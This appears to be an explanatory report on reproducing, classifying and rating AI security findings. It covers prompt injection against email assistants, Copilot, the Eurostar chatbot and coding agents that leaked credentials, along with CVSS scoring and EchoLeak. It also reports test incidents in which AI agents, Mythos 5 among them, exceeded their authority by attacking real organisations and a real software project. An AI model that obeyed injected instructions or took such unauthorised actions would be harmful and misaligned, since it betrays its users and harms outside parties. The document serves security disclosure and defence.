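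*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports results from a real model, though a very small one doing a single summarising task. Sending the same malicious prompt ten times succeeded at least once in an estimated 93.6% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, a success rate of roughly 50% per attempt would have given 99.9%. Assuming independence therefore slightly overstated the attacker's chance of success, and the error could be much larger for a product with caches, memory and different account settings. A reviewer can guard against this by starting each run in a new session, spreading the runs over several accounts and days, and reporting the count for each account.

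A silent update can also occur partway through the test. If all three leaks came in the first 20 of the reviewer's 50 runs, the overall leak rate of 6% might be an average of a version that leaked 15% of the time and one that never leaked. Even if the leak rate had stayed constant, all three leaks would fall in the first 20 runs about 6% of the time by chance, so the pattern would be suspicious but not conclusive. Recording the time of each run at least lets the reviewer see the pattern.

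In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. Across five unchanged repeats, 5.42% of the questions changed label at least once. The repeats came five months after the main experiment and used a general model name, not a dated version, so Yorke could not separate the effect of different settings from changes in the model over time.

Attackers can switch to a new input after the vendor fixes the failure on the original one. When CAISI tested a Claude model from October 2024, the best older attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then wrote new attacks for that model, and the best of those worked 81% of the time on tasks the testers had not used to develop it. Three hundred clean runs of the original email would therefore be weak evidence of how the system would handle an attacker's next email, so the engineer should also test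 rewritten versions.

If the fix is a rule outside the model, such as a block on unknown web addresses, the engineer can test it by making the assistant's browsing tool request such an address. A blocked request is better evidence than hundreds of summaries without a failure, because the block doesn't depend on what the model writes.

### Where a run begins

A failure's rate also depends on where each run starts. In July 2026 AISI gave several AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten to its model Mythos 5, which made 43 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's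 Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed that run from a particular point, the model began the attack 83% of the time.

The 83% is the chance of the attack once the model has reached that point. Most complete runs may never reach it, so the figure does not conflict with nine in 43. To get the rate for complete runs, an evaluator would have to multiply the 83% by the chance of reaching that point, then add the chance of the same attack by other routes.

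Replays are still useful when complete runs are slow. In a September 2026 assessment of other incidents, Anthropic describes runs with 10 to 34 hours of active work each, so 300 repeats would take at least 3,000 hours. One of its research models had broken into outside systems, then stopped when it realised they were real. In most replays it carried on, which suggests that it stopped by chance the first time. A single clean run of the email assistant may also be due to chance.

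Replays also let investigators change one fact at a time. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from an edited summary of its earlier work, using simulated tools so that nobody could be harmed. Even when the summary included a section telling it not to attack, the model attacked in three of 25 samples. Reporting the count lets readers calculate a 95% confidence interval, about 4% to 30%. The instruction did not reliably prevent attacks, but 25 samples are too few to treat 12% as a precise rate.

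### Four results a vendor can report

"Could not reproduce" covers several different situations, and the vendor should say which one applies.

A failure counts as reproduced once the vendor has seen it recur a single time. The vendor can then treat it as real and move on to its severity and a fix. One recurrence in ten tries does not confirm the reviewer's reported rate of 6%, however, so the vendor should report its own count. A failure that occurs 6% of the time is still real, even if it falls below the 50% threshold for OpenAI's bounty.

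*Not reproduced in n runs* supports only an upper bound on the failure rate, for the version and settings the engineer used. After ten clean runs, the vendor can say that the rate is probably below 26%, but can't fairly close the email case on that basis. After 150 clean runs on the same version, the vendor would have good reason to doubt the reviewer's estimate, and the two sides should compare accounts, settings and logs before either tests further.

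A vendor should report *not reproducible because the system changed* only if it can identify the change and can no longer run the old version. The original evidence still counts, though it is neither confirmed nor refuted. The vendor also can't call the problem fixed, since a change may only make a failure rarer. In Anthropic's simulation of one of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about those figures because the newer models took the action only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. A vendor that still has the old version should test it, and test the current version separately.

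*Refuted* requires evidence that the reported event did not happen or had another cause. For example, the logs might show that the reviewer's browser, not the assistant, opened the address. Clean runs can refute a claimed rate. If a reviewer says the email works half the time, 50 clean runs under the same conditions make that untenable, but they can't show that a recorded leak never occurred. The vendor can close a refuted finding and should give the reviewer the evidence so that they can answer it.

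### A minimum reporting rule

Whenever either side makes a claim about how often a failure occurs, it should give the number of runs, the number of failures, the 95% interval, the version and the dates. For the email assistant, the two entries could be:

- Reviewer: 3 failures in 50 runs (6%, interval 2% to 16%); app build as shown on the settings page, server version not shown; 3–5 March 2026.
- Vendor: 0 failures in 10 runs (upper bound 26%); same app build, server version from internal records; 17 March 2026.

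A reader can see from these that the results are compatible and that the vendor may have tested a different version. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. The vendor's upper bound should likewise lapse when the model, its instructions or its tools change. The reviewer's record of what happened in March doesn't lapse, although it may no longer describe the current product.

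Testers should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as a third failure appears tends to exaggerate the failure rate. They should also exclude from the count the run in which they discovered the failure. If a tester tries 40 different emails and reports the one that worked, that run was selected because it succeeded, so only fresh runs of the same email can show how often it works.

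The rule works poorly when one user's data appears in another user's answer. An employee who sees a stranger's document has observed one failure but doesn't know how many runs to divide it by. Treating it as one failure in one run would give an interval of 21% to 100%, which is meaningless because the employee would not have written in without the leak. The entry should read "one failure observed, number of runs unknown".

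Repeated testing is also a poor way to investigate such a leak. If it affected one answer in 100,000 and the product gave ten million answers a day, about 100 users a day would see somebody else's data. Ruling out that rate by testing would take about 300,000 runs without a leak. The vendor should search its logs instead. AISI discovered its own incident because security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI concluded that behaviour that was "possible, sustained, and new" deserved attention, even though it could not say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere.

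The reporting rule should apply only to claims about frequency. A single apparent leak of one user's document to another is reason enough for an urgent investigation, although the logs may show that the owner had shared the document with the other user's whole company, so the assistant was allowed to quote it.

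## When is an AI system's bad behaviour a security vulnerability?

A vendor can reproduce a failure and still close the report because it does not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. These disputes often look like disputes about severity, with the reviewer asking for "high" and the vendor offering "none", but neither says what would make the behaviour a security matter. They should settle that before they discuss ratings.

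### Two tests for a vulnerability

Vendors usually ask whether an attacker crossed a security boundary that the vendor defends, and whether the reviewer has shown that this caused harm. Some people outside the vendors use the same test, including mldangelo, a blogger who works on Promptfoo, an open-source tool for attacking language models. In this blogger's version, the boundaries include login checks and the separation between users, and the harms include stolen data and unauthorised actions. Similarly, under its bounty terms for AI products, Microsoft typically pays nothing for a prompt injection that has no security impact on anyone but the attacker.

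Many reviewers use a broader test. They ask whether an outsider made the system act against its user or its operator (the organisation that put it into service), regardless of what the vendor promised.

The invented email assistant shows where the two tests part.

| What happens | Vendor test | Reviewer test |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's email makes the assistant send a company file to an outside address | Vulnerability, because the vendor said this never happens and the test string arrived | Vulnerability |
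| A stranger's email makes the assistant leave a fraud warning out of its summary | Probably not, because the vendor never promised complete summaries | Vulnerability |
| A stranger's email makes the assistant write its summary in rhyme | No | Yes, but trivial |
| A worker gets the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions | Only if they contain something secret | Arguable, because the operator may have wanted them hidden |
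| The assistant gets a date wrong with no attacker involved | No | No |

The missing fraud warning is the best argument against the vendor test. Without the warning, a worker could pay a false invoice even though no data has crossed a boundary the vendor set. Vendors also choose what to promise, so a vendor that promises very little will have few vulnerabilities under this test.

The reviewer test is too broad because it would count the rhyming summary as a vulnerability. Outside text can steer almost any language model to some extent, so nearly every product that reads email or web pages would fail the test. An engineer who receives such a finding learns little about what to repair.

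### Is prompt injection the flaw or the way in?

In November 2025, two friends who work in security disagreed publicly about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability. One of them, the bug bounty hunter Joseph Thacker, argues in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* that about 95% of the time the real flaw is what the application lets the model do after it reads the hostile text. He bases this estimate on experience and gives no count to support it.

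His example is an application that lets people chat with their email. A hostile message could leak data through remote images that the application loads automatically, through mail that the assistant sends, or through web addresses that it opens. The vendor could fix these problems by loading images only from trusted sites, making the user approve outgoing mail, and letting the assistant open only addresses the user supplied. Telling the model to ignore instructions in emails also helps, but attackers can usually bypass that instruction.

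Thacker also complains that some bounty managers see "prompt injection" in the titles of two reports and close one as a duplicate, although the bugs are different and need different fixes. He recommends titles such as "Unauthorized Web Requests via AI Agent". For the email assistant, that title would direct the engineer to the browsing tool, which the vendor can restrict, rather than to the model's tendency to follow instructions in text, which the vendor mostly can't change.

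Thacker makes an exception for systems whose judgement is the product. For example, an attacker could write text into security logs that makes an AI monitoring tool ignore a real attack. Taking tools away from the model would not help, because the missed alert is the harm. Having a person check every log entry would make the AI tool unnecessary. The recruiter's system that scores CVs and the email summary without its fraud warning have the same weakness. Thacker's 5% may be too low for products that mainly score, sort or approve things.

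Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replies that a flaw without a patch is still a vulnerability. He compares it to the Pope walking into a crowd of thousands of strangers, which makes him vulnerable even though his job requires it and the Vatican accepts the risk. An organisation that dismisses such exposure as part of the job also stops looking for alternatives.

Miessler also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which security professionals call a vulnerability and the Common Weakness Enumeration lists as CWE-89. In both cases, he argues, the system confuses data with commands. He concedes that language models lack the remedy that databases have, as David C also argues.

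The comparison with SQL injection supports a weaker conclusion than Miessler draws from it. CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, is in the Common Weakness Enumeration, which lists kinds of mistake, whereas the CVE catalogue lists particular flaws in particular products. The comparison therefore supports treating prompt injection as a recognised kind of weakness. It doesn't justify a separate finding for every product that contains a language model, just as a database doesn't get a CVE entry merely for accepting commands.

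Thacker's argument holds for a report that asks a vendor to fix something. Miessler nearly agrees, accepting in a note that bounty programmes need to see a specific attack and its impact. Miessler's own argument holds for anyone judging the risk of a whole system, such as a company deciding whether to buy the email assistant. If the vendor blocks unknown web addresses and closes the case, the model will still follow strangers' instructions, and the next tool the vendor adds may create a new way for the data to leak. Poireault (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit group that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a conference in June 2026.

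### What vendors accept, and why they refuse

The best evidence on how vendors define a vulnerability is a study by Piao and colleagues at the University of Edinburgh, which examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research company. To find each vendor's policy, they checked bounty platforms, search engines and security.txt files, which websites use to publish a security contact. They found a policy or contact page for 168 vendors. The other 96 (36%) had no disclosure channel.

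Only 48 of the 264 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The researchers split the relevant passages from those 48 policies into 422 units and labelled each by theme. Two of them first labelled the same 100 units independently and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The policies named AI problems 140 times, counting each as in or out of scope. These are some of the totals:

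| Problem named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements the model makes up) | 1 | 6 |

Vendors accept problems much more readily when the policy defines them by the security goal at stake. Across the full list, 29 of 32 such mentions were in scope, compared with 25 of 50 for problems with generated content and similar features. A reviewer who can truthfully report "a stranger read company files" should therefore lead with that, then name prompt injection as the method.

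The study's numbers are small, and a policy only roughly indicates how a vendor will handle an actual report. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, doesn't mention AI vulnerabilities in its policy but has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. The study also stops in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its bounty for hijacked agents.

A vendor may also call a report "out of scope" only because the reviewer sent it to the wrong place. Eight vendors, including OpenAI at the time, sent AI problems to a separate channel that paid no rewards. Microsoft tells researchers that a report outside its AI bounty may still earn an award under its standard policy. A vendor that refuses a bounty should say whether it also denies that the behaviour is a vulnerability, since the reviewer can't tell from the refusal.

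Piao and colleagues counted the reasons vendors gave for exclusions: a lack of demonstrated impact (eight vendors), expected behaviour (seven), a lack of reproducibility (five), low risk (four) and the impossibility of a patch (two).

When a vendor answers a report by calling the behaviour "expected", the word can mean that engineers predicted it or that customers agreed to it, and vendors benefit when the two are confused. Engineers can predict that a model will sometimes obey a stranger's email, but that does not mean customers have agreed to it. The reply is fair where the behaviour affects only the person who triggers it, which is one of Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks, but weak where it harms someone else.

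"By design" has a similar gap. The email assistant is designed to read incoming mail and open web addresses, but nobody designed it to post company files to a stranger. Under its severity criteria for Windows, if an attacker can combine a vulnerability with by-design behaviour to do something worse, Microsoft rates the vulnerability by the worse result. The same reasoning applies to an assistant with tools, although the criteria cover an operating system.

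As Miessler argues, the lack of a patch is a poor reason to deny that a finding is a vulnerability, though it may be a good reason to send the finding to researchers instead of the repair queue. The most serious objection is a lack of demonstrated impact, which decided much of the argument over Copilot and Eurostar.

### Copilot: no boundary crossed

In January 2026 Microsoft and a security engineer, John Russell, disagreed publicly about Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. According to TecnetOne, a company that blogs about security, Russell found that prompt injection could expose the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. He also found that a user could get restricted file types past the upload filter and run commands in Copilot's isolated Linux environment.

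Microsoft declined the findings as out of scope under its published criteria. Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) quotes Microsoft's statement in Japanese from a report by BleepingComputer. Microsoft gave several possible reasons: nobody had breached a security boundary, the effects stayed within the finder's own environment, or the exposed information was low-privilege, which Microsoft doesn't treat as a vulnerability. In the quoted statement, Microsoft did not say which reason applied to which finding.

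The argument that a leaked system prompt is not a vulnerability is convincing, unless the prompt held something sensitive. According to TecnetOne, OWASP does not consider exposure a vulnerability in itself, but sees a risk if the prompt contains sensitive data or the operator relies on the prompt to enforce security rules. Practice varies, however. mldangelo points out that Anthropic and xAI publish prompts for some of their products, while 0DIN, a bounty programme for AI flaws, treats extraction of a system prompt as a breach of confidentiality.

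The reply also holds for the Linux commands, at least on the public evidence. An isolated environment is meant to stop whatever runs inside it from reaching anything else. To establish a vulnerability, Russell would have needed to show a command that affected another user or Microsoft's own systems.

The upload filter is harder to dismiss because a user got past a restriction that Microsoft had put in place. The bypass defeats a security control if the filter protects Microsoft's servers from dangerous files, but it is only a nuisance if the filter just keeps out formats that Copilot handles badly. Microsoft could have ended that part of the dispute by saying what the filter was for.

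Russell argued that Anthropic's Claude refuses the same inputs. This is good evidence that language models don't have to behave like Copilot, but it doesn't answer Microsoft's main point, because avoidable behaviour can still be harmless.

Microsoft does accept that prompt injection can be a vulnerability. Its severity criteria for AI systems include a category for manipulating a model's response to an individual request. It also fixed a different Copilot attack that month. Varonis, a data security company, had found that a link to Copilot could carry instructions that leaked information the victim had shared with the assistant earlier, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot AI attack took just a single click to compromise users*. Microsoft later fixed SearchLeak, an attack chain that could also expose users' data. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* describes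 it as especially serious because Copilot works across a whole organisation's documents and mail.

In the Varonis case the attacker and the victim were different people, whereas Microsoft thought Russell's findings affected only the person who carried them out. This distinction is clear enough for a reviewer to apply before writing a report.

### Eurostar: no harm shown

Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, examined the public chatbot of Eurostar, the cross-Channel rail operator, and published four findings in December 2025:

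- The chatbot's server checked only the latest message against its rules, so a user could slip forbidden text into the earlier history.
- A user could extract the system prompt.
- The chatbot's page displayed web code from the model's answers without cleaning it first.
- The server accepted made-up identifiers for conversations and messages.

Eurostar has said the chatbot was never connected to customer accounts and no data was at risk, according to City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, which adds that the flaws are now fixed. Pen Test Partners agreed that the chatbot had no access to sensitive customer data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the firm was concerned the same flaws could become serious if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings or personal information.

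mldangelo judged that most of this was not a vulnerability. Bypassing the rules of a help chatbot that has no tools only gets the user different text. The unsafe display of web code was a real bug, but Pen Test Partners had shown it only as "self-XSS", meaning that the code runs in the browser of the person who typed it in. The unchecked identifiers might have let one customer reach another's conversation, but nobody had demonstrated it. mldangelo would have accepted the findings as vulnerabilities if the firm had read another user's chats, changed a booking, or run code in the browser of a different customer or a support agent.

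On the published evidence, mldangelo is right about severity, and Pen Test Partners itself wrote that the issues "weren't desperately serious". But the firm was not entirely to blame for the missing evidence on the identifiers because, as mldangelo acknowledges, testing access to other users' conversations would have been out of scope. A vendor can't reasonably forbid a test and then reject the finding because nobody ran it. Eurostar could have given the firm two test accounts, or had its own staff try the identifiers and report the result.

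A report should not rate a bypass as a leak of bookings if the chatbot can't yet reach them. The firm could still have recorded the bypass as a weakness that would become a vulnerability once the chatbot gained access to customer accounts. Eurostar would then have known to check for it before granting that access.

Even so, Eurostar handled the report badly. Pen Test Partners first reported the problems in mid-June through Eurostar's own disclosure process and got no answer. It followed up several times by email and then through LinkedIn. A vendor that thinks a report describes expected behaviour can say so in one paragraph. The reviewer can then supply the missing evidence or drop the claim.

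### Coding agents: harm shown, little public notice

Aonan Guan, a security engineer, and two researchers from Johns Hopkins University studied coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where many programmers store and discuss their code. On GitHub, the agents read text that outsiders can write, such as the titles of proposed code changes. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that hostile text made all three reveal credentials, the keys and tokens that give access to a project or a paid service.

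These findings pass both tests. The attacker was an outsider, the victim was the project's owner, and the credentials appeared where the attacker could collect them. All three vendors eventually confirmed the reports and paid, though they described the problem very differently.

| Vendor | Bounty | What the vendor said | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $100 | Critical, but the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | Blocked one command and revised the documentation |
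| Google | $1,337 | Accepted the report | Added protective instructions to the model's prompt |
| GitHub | $500 | A known "architectural limitation" | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

GitHub at first closed the report. According to Guan's account in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft Claude Code Gemini Cli* (2026), the company called it a known issue without significant risk and also said it had been unable to reproduce it. Those replies are hard to reconcile, since the first concedes the behaviour and the second puts it in doubt. Guan then reverse-engineered the agent's program and sent GitHub the code of the filters meant to keep credentials away from the model's commands. GitHub had evidently built the product to prevent what Guan had done, and it reopened the case.

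That argument was better than any general claim about prompt injection. When a vendor has published no promise, a control in the product can show which boundary the vendor meant to defend. Russell might have made the same argument about Copilot's upload filter if the filter's purpose had been as clear.

Anthropic's "by design" reply was stronger because the company had put the limit in writing. Its instructions for *Claude Code Security Review* warn that the tool is not hardened against prompt injection and that people should use it only on code changes from sources they trust. They also recommend a GitHub setting that requires a maintainer to approve outside contributors' changes before the tool runs. Customers who read these instructions can act on them, but Anthropic revised its security warnings after Guan's report, so people who had already installed the tool may never have seen the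 revised version. The sample configuration in the same instructions also starts the tool on every proposed change. By default, GitHub withholds credentials from changes proposed by outsiders, as Guan notes, which protects many projects but not those that have altered this default.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* found that none of the three vendors had issued a CVE number or a public advisory for Guan's findings. Software that scans a company's systems for known flaws generally relies on such entries, so a company running an older version would get no warning. GitHub described its $500 payment as thanks for a thoughtful submission, so a bounty is uncertain evidence that the vendor considers the behaviour a vulnerability.

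Vendors gave more notice of similar findings later in the year. Deeba's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE* reports that Pillar Security demonstrated an attack on Google's Gemini CLI on 20 April, five days after Guan's post, and that Google had published an advisory and patches by 24 April. In August a team from Novee presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that Anthropic issued several patches and a CVE number, Google changed which inputs its agent trusts when it runs unattended, and OpenAI documented one of its instruction files as untrusted. The comparison is rough because the later attacks differed in detail and some went further, but vendors can clearly handle prompt injection through their usual advisories when the report shows what the attacker gains.

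### Name the boundary and the promise

A report should identify the boundary that the attacker crossed and cite the vendor's promise to defend it. For the email assistant, the vendor's statement about outside addresses both defines the boundary and promises to defend it. The report should also identify who is harmed. Most vendors will close a report if the only person harmed is the one who typed the prompt.

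The most useful promise is a specific one in the product's security documentation or the scope of its bug bounty. A description of a setting or permission is almost as useful. If the vendor tells administrators in writing that turning off web access stops the assistant from contacting outside servers, a reviewer can hold the vendor to that. Advertising phrases such as "secure by default" are much weaker, because the reviewer and the vendor will disagree about what they mean. If no document makes a specific promise, the reviewer can point to a control whose purpose is obvious, as Guan did.

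Sometimes the vendor treats a user's decision as the security boundary. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* describes a finding that the vendor declined because it believed Workspace Trust should handle the problem. This feature asks programmers whether they trust a folder before the editor runs code from it. The reviewer's best answer is to quote what the programmer sees when asked, because someone who agrees to run a project's code may not realise that they are also letting its file names act as instructions to an AI assistant.

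The rule should not be used to suppress findings that no promise covers. For example, a reviewer who finds that a stranger can remove fraud warnings from email summaries should write "no promise found", explain who could lose money, and ask the vendor whether it intends to defend against this. If the vendor says no, customers at least learn that they need another way to catch fraudulent invoices.

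Vendors should accept the same burden when they reply. A vendor that calls a behaviour "by design" should link to documentation of that design that was available to customers before the report arrived. If there is none, the vendor should write it, even if the product doesn't change.

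## How should a severity rating be justified?

Once the vendor accepts that the email assistant's leak is a vulnerability, the two sides have to agree on how bad it is. A good justification shows which assumptions and evidence led to the rating, so that someone who disagrees can work out what rating other assumptions would give. A label such as "high" or a number isn't enough on its own.

### Three uses for one number

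Vendors use ratings to decide what to fix first, how urgently to notify customers, and how large rewards should be. Each use depends on different facts. Engineers need to know how much harm a week's delay could do. Customers need to know whether strangers could have read their files, and whether they need to install or switch off anything. Whoever sets the rewards also has to consider which reports the company wants more of.

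Bug bounty rewards are a poor guide to severity. Anthropic called Aonan Guan's attack on its coding agent critical but paid $100 for it. Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, sets different maximum rewards for different products, even though the victim's loss may be the same. According to SecurityWeek, it pays up to $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data from flagship and standard products but at most $10,000 for the same theft from its "other" tier.

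The most common severity scale is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which is owned by FIRST, a US non-profit. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) stresses that the CVSS base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Companies often use it alone anyway, according to earlier research summarised in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023).

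### How CVSS turns answers into a score

Version 4.0 is current, but many published scores, including those for the Copilot flaw discussed below, use version 3.1. In version 3.1, an analyst answers eight questions to get the base score. FIRST publishes a fixed weight for each answer except the one on scope.

| Question | Answers and weights | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where can the attacker be? | Anywhere on a network 0.85; nearby network 0.62; local access 0.55; touching the device 0.2 | Network |
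| How much effort does the attack take? | Low 0.77; high 0.44 | Low |
| What privileges does the attacker need? | None 0.85; low 0.62 (0.68 if scope changes); high 0.27 (0.5 if scope changes) | None |
| Must another person do something? | No 0.85; yes 0.62 | Yes, ask for a summary |
| Does the harm reach a component under a different security authority (scope)? | Unchanged or changed; the answer selects the formula | Changed |
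| How much confidentiality is lost? | None 0; low 0.22; high 0.56 | High |
| How much integrity is lost? | As above | None |
| How much availability is lost? | As above | None |

The formulas, which NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* also lists, combine the weights in three steps. (NVD is the US National Vulnerability Database.) The first four answers give a measure of how easy the attack is:

Exploitability = 8.22 × access × effort × privileges × user action

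The last three give a measure of the damage, where C, I and A are the weights for confidentiality, integrity and availability:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Scope then determines how the two combine:

- Unchanged: Impact = 6.42 × ISS, and the score is Impact + Exploitability.
- Changed: Impact = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15, and the score is 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability).

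The analyst rounds the result up to one decimal place and caps it at 10. If there is no impact, the score is 0. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 to 10 Critical.

With the answers in the table, the email assistant's leak scores 7.4, or High. Changing one answer at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Changed answer | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | High |
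| No user action needed | 8.6 | High |
| Scope unchanged | 6.5 | Medium |
| High effort | 6.1 | Medium |
| Low loss of confidentiality | 4.7 | Medium |

Earlier, the reviewer called this leak critical, and the vendor called it low because the test account held nothing of value. Under CVSS, the leak is not critical because none of these scores reaches 9.0, the minimum for that rating. The vendor's reason is also invalid, because FIRST bases the score on the reasonable worst case across customers, not on the contents of a test account.

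The decimal places make the scores look more precise than they are. FIRST's experts grouped combinations of answers by severity, then fitted the formula to those judgements, accepting errors of up to half a point. According to FIRST, a combination the experts regarded as High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

### EchoLeak: two official scores

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. It could make the model leak chat histories, documents and SharePoint files without any action by the user, according to Field Effect's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

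Microsoft scored the vulnerability 9.3 (Critical), while NVD scored it 7.5 (High). The record at GCVE (2025), an online vulnerability database, contains both vectors, the strings of abbreviated answers used to calculate the scores.

They agree on six answers. Both describe an attack over a network that takes little effort and needs no privileges or user action, with a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of availability. Microsoft answered that scope changed (S:C) and that there was a low loss of integrity (I:L), while NVD answered that scope was unchanged (S:U) and integrity unaffected (I:N). Recomputing the scores gives:

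| Step | Microsoft | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| ISS | 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657 | 1 − 0.44 = 0.56 |
| Impact | 4.72 | 3.60 |
| Before rounding | 1.08 × 8.60 = 9.29 | 7.48 |
| Score | 9.3 | 7.5 |

Changing only the scope in NVD's answers raises the score to 8.6, and changing only integrity raises it to 8.2. The score therefore reaches Critical only with Microsoft's answers on both.

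The record contains no reasons for either set of answers. Microsoft seems to have the better case on scope. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, but SharePoint is a separate product that people use without Copilot. NVD could reply that Copilot was reading with the user's permissions, so it never broke SharePoint's access rules. On integrity, the public description mentions only disclosure, which favours NVD, although Microsoft may know of an effect it hasn't published. The public evidence therefore best supports a score of 8.6, which neither Microsoft nor NVD gave.

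NVD has explained itself better elsewhere. When comparing its answers with another vendor's, NVD lists both question by question and gives a reason for each difference. One reason is "No identification of security boundaries being crossed", from which a vendor can tell that it has to name the boundary.

FIRST dropped the scope question in version 4.0 of CVSS. The analyst now rates damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to any other system, so anyone who claims wider harm has to specify whether it affects the other system's confidentiality, integrity or availability.

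Microsoft's vector also includes optional answers about the state of the threat. Microsoft listed exploit code as unproven and an official fix as available, which multiplies the score by 0.91 and 0.95 and brings it to 8.1. By Microsoft's own answers, then, the flaw is Critical without these adjustments and High with them. A published score should therefore specify which groups of questions it covers. In FIRST's labels for version 4.0, for example, CVSS-B means the base questions alone, and CVSS-BTE adds threat and environment.

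### How reliable are ratings?

Trained raters often disagree. Wunder and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score common types of vulnerability under version 3.1, and the users' answers on access, user action and scope were inconsistent. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% of those 59 gave at least one a different severity. Inconsistency depended more on the questions than on the raters' experience. In the sample, 85% considered CVSS inconsistent, though 80% found it useful, and 30% had never read its documentation.

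The researchers deliberately chose vulnerabilities and questions likely to be hard to rate, so raters may agree more on routine cases. The 68% is a share of people, each of whom rated several vulnerabilities, so the share of individual ratings that changed should be lower. The vulnerabilities were in ordinary software, but disputes over AI findings often depend on the same questions about user action and scope.

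Earlier studies that Wunder and colleagues summarise also found disagreement about ratings. In one with 384 participants, 38% of ratings under CVSS version 2 differed in severity from NVD's. A study of version 3.0 left out scope because even the system's designers disagreed about how to rate it.

In Cobalt's figures, reported by Help Net Security, the share of findings rated high-risk has been 2.7 times as large for AI systems as for other systems for two years. AI systems may have worse flaws, or testers may rate unfamiliar flaws more harshly. The data can't distinguish these explanations because the ratings come from Cobalt's own testers.

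Cobalt also reports that organisations focusing on verified, exploitable flaws were 4.5 times as likely to meet their repair deadlines. But Cobalt sells that kind of verification, and well-run organisations may do both without one causing the other. The difference between companies is better evidence that severity labels don't determine repair speed. The best performers left a high-risk finding open for about ten days, while the slowest left equivalent findings open for an average of 249 days.

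Few published vulnerabilities lead to known attacks. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation, counted 1,061 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 found with AI's help and confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Anthropic's Project Glasswing found over 23,000 problems, which led to only 126 published entries and one confirmed attack.

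AI helped to find these flaws, but most of them aren't in AI products, so we can learn little from them about prompt injection. The count also leaves out attacks that nobody noticed or that haven't happened yet. Among exploited flaws, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack was 80 days, which left little time for attacks on many of the flaws published in June. Joos doesn't break the 14 down by severity, so we can't tell from the figures whether high ratings predicted the attacks. The figures do show that a long list of severe findings is weak evidence of imminent attacks.

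### Where CVSS fits AI systems badly

CVSS has no metric for how often an attack succeeds. Version 3.1 rates attack complexity as low if the attacker can expect "repeatable success", and high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control. The email assistant leaked in three runs out of 50. One analyst could rate the complexity high because most emails fail, which would give a score of 6.1. Another could rate it low because sending 49 emails takes almost no effort and gives a 95% chance of at least one leak, which would give a score of 7.4.

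FIRST partly addressed this in version 4.0 by separating the effort of defeating a defence from the conditions an attack needs. The guide distinguishes evading a defence from repeating an attack until the timing happens to be right, and the email leak resembles the second. The separation can change the severity label. Amazon scored one flaw, which let a crafted prompt make an agent run code without asking its user, at 8.1 (High) under version 3.1 and 9.2 (Critical) under version 4.0, according to the entry in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. Neither version records whether an attack works 6% or 60% of the time, so the report should give the rate beside the score.

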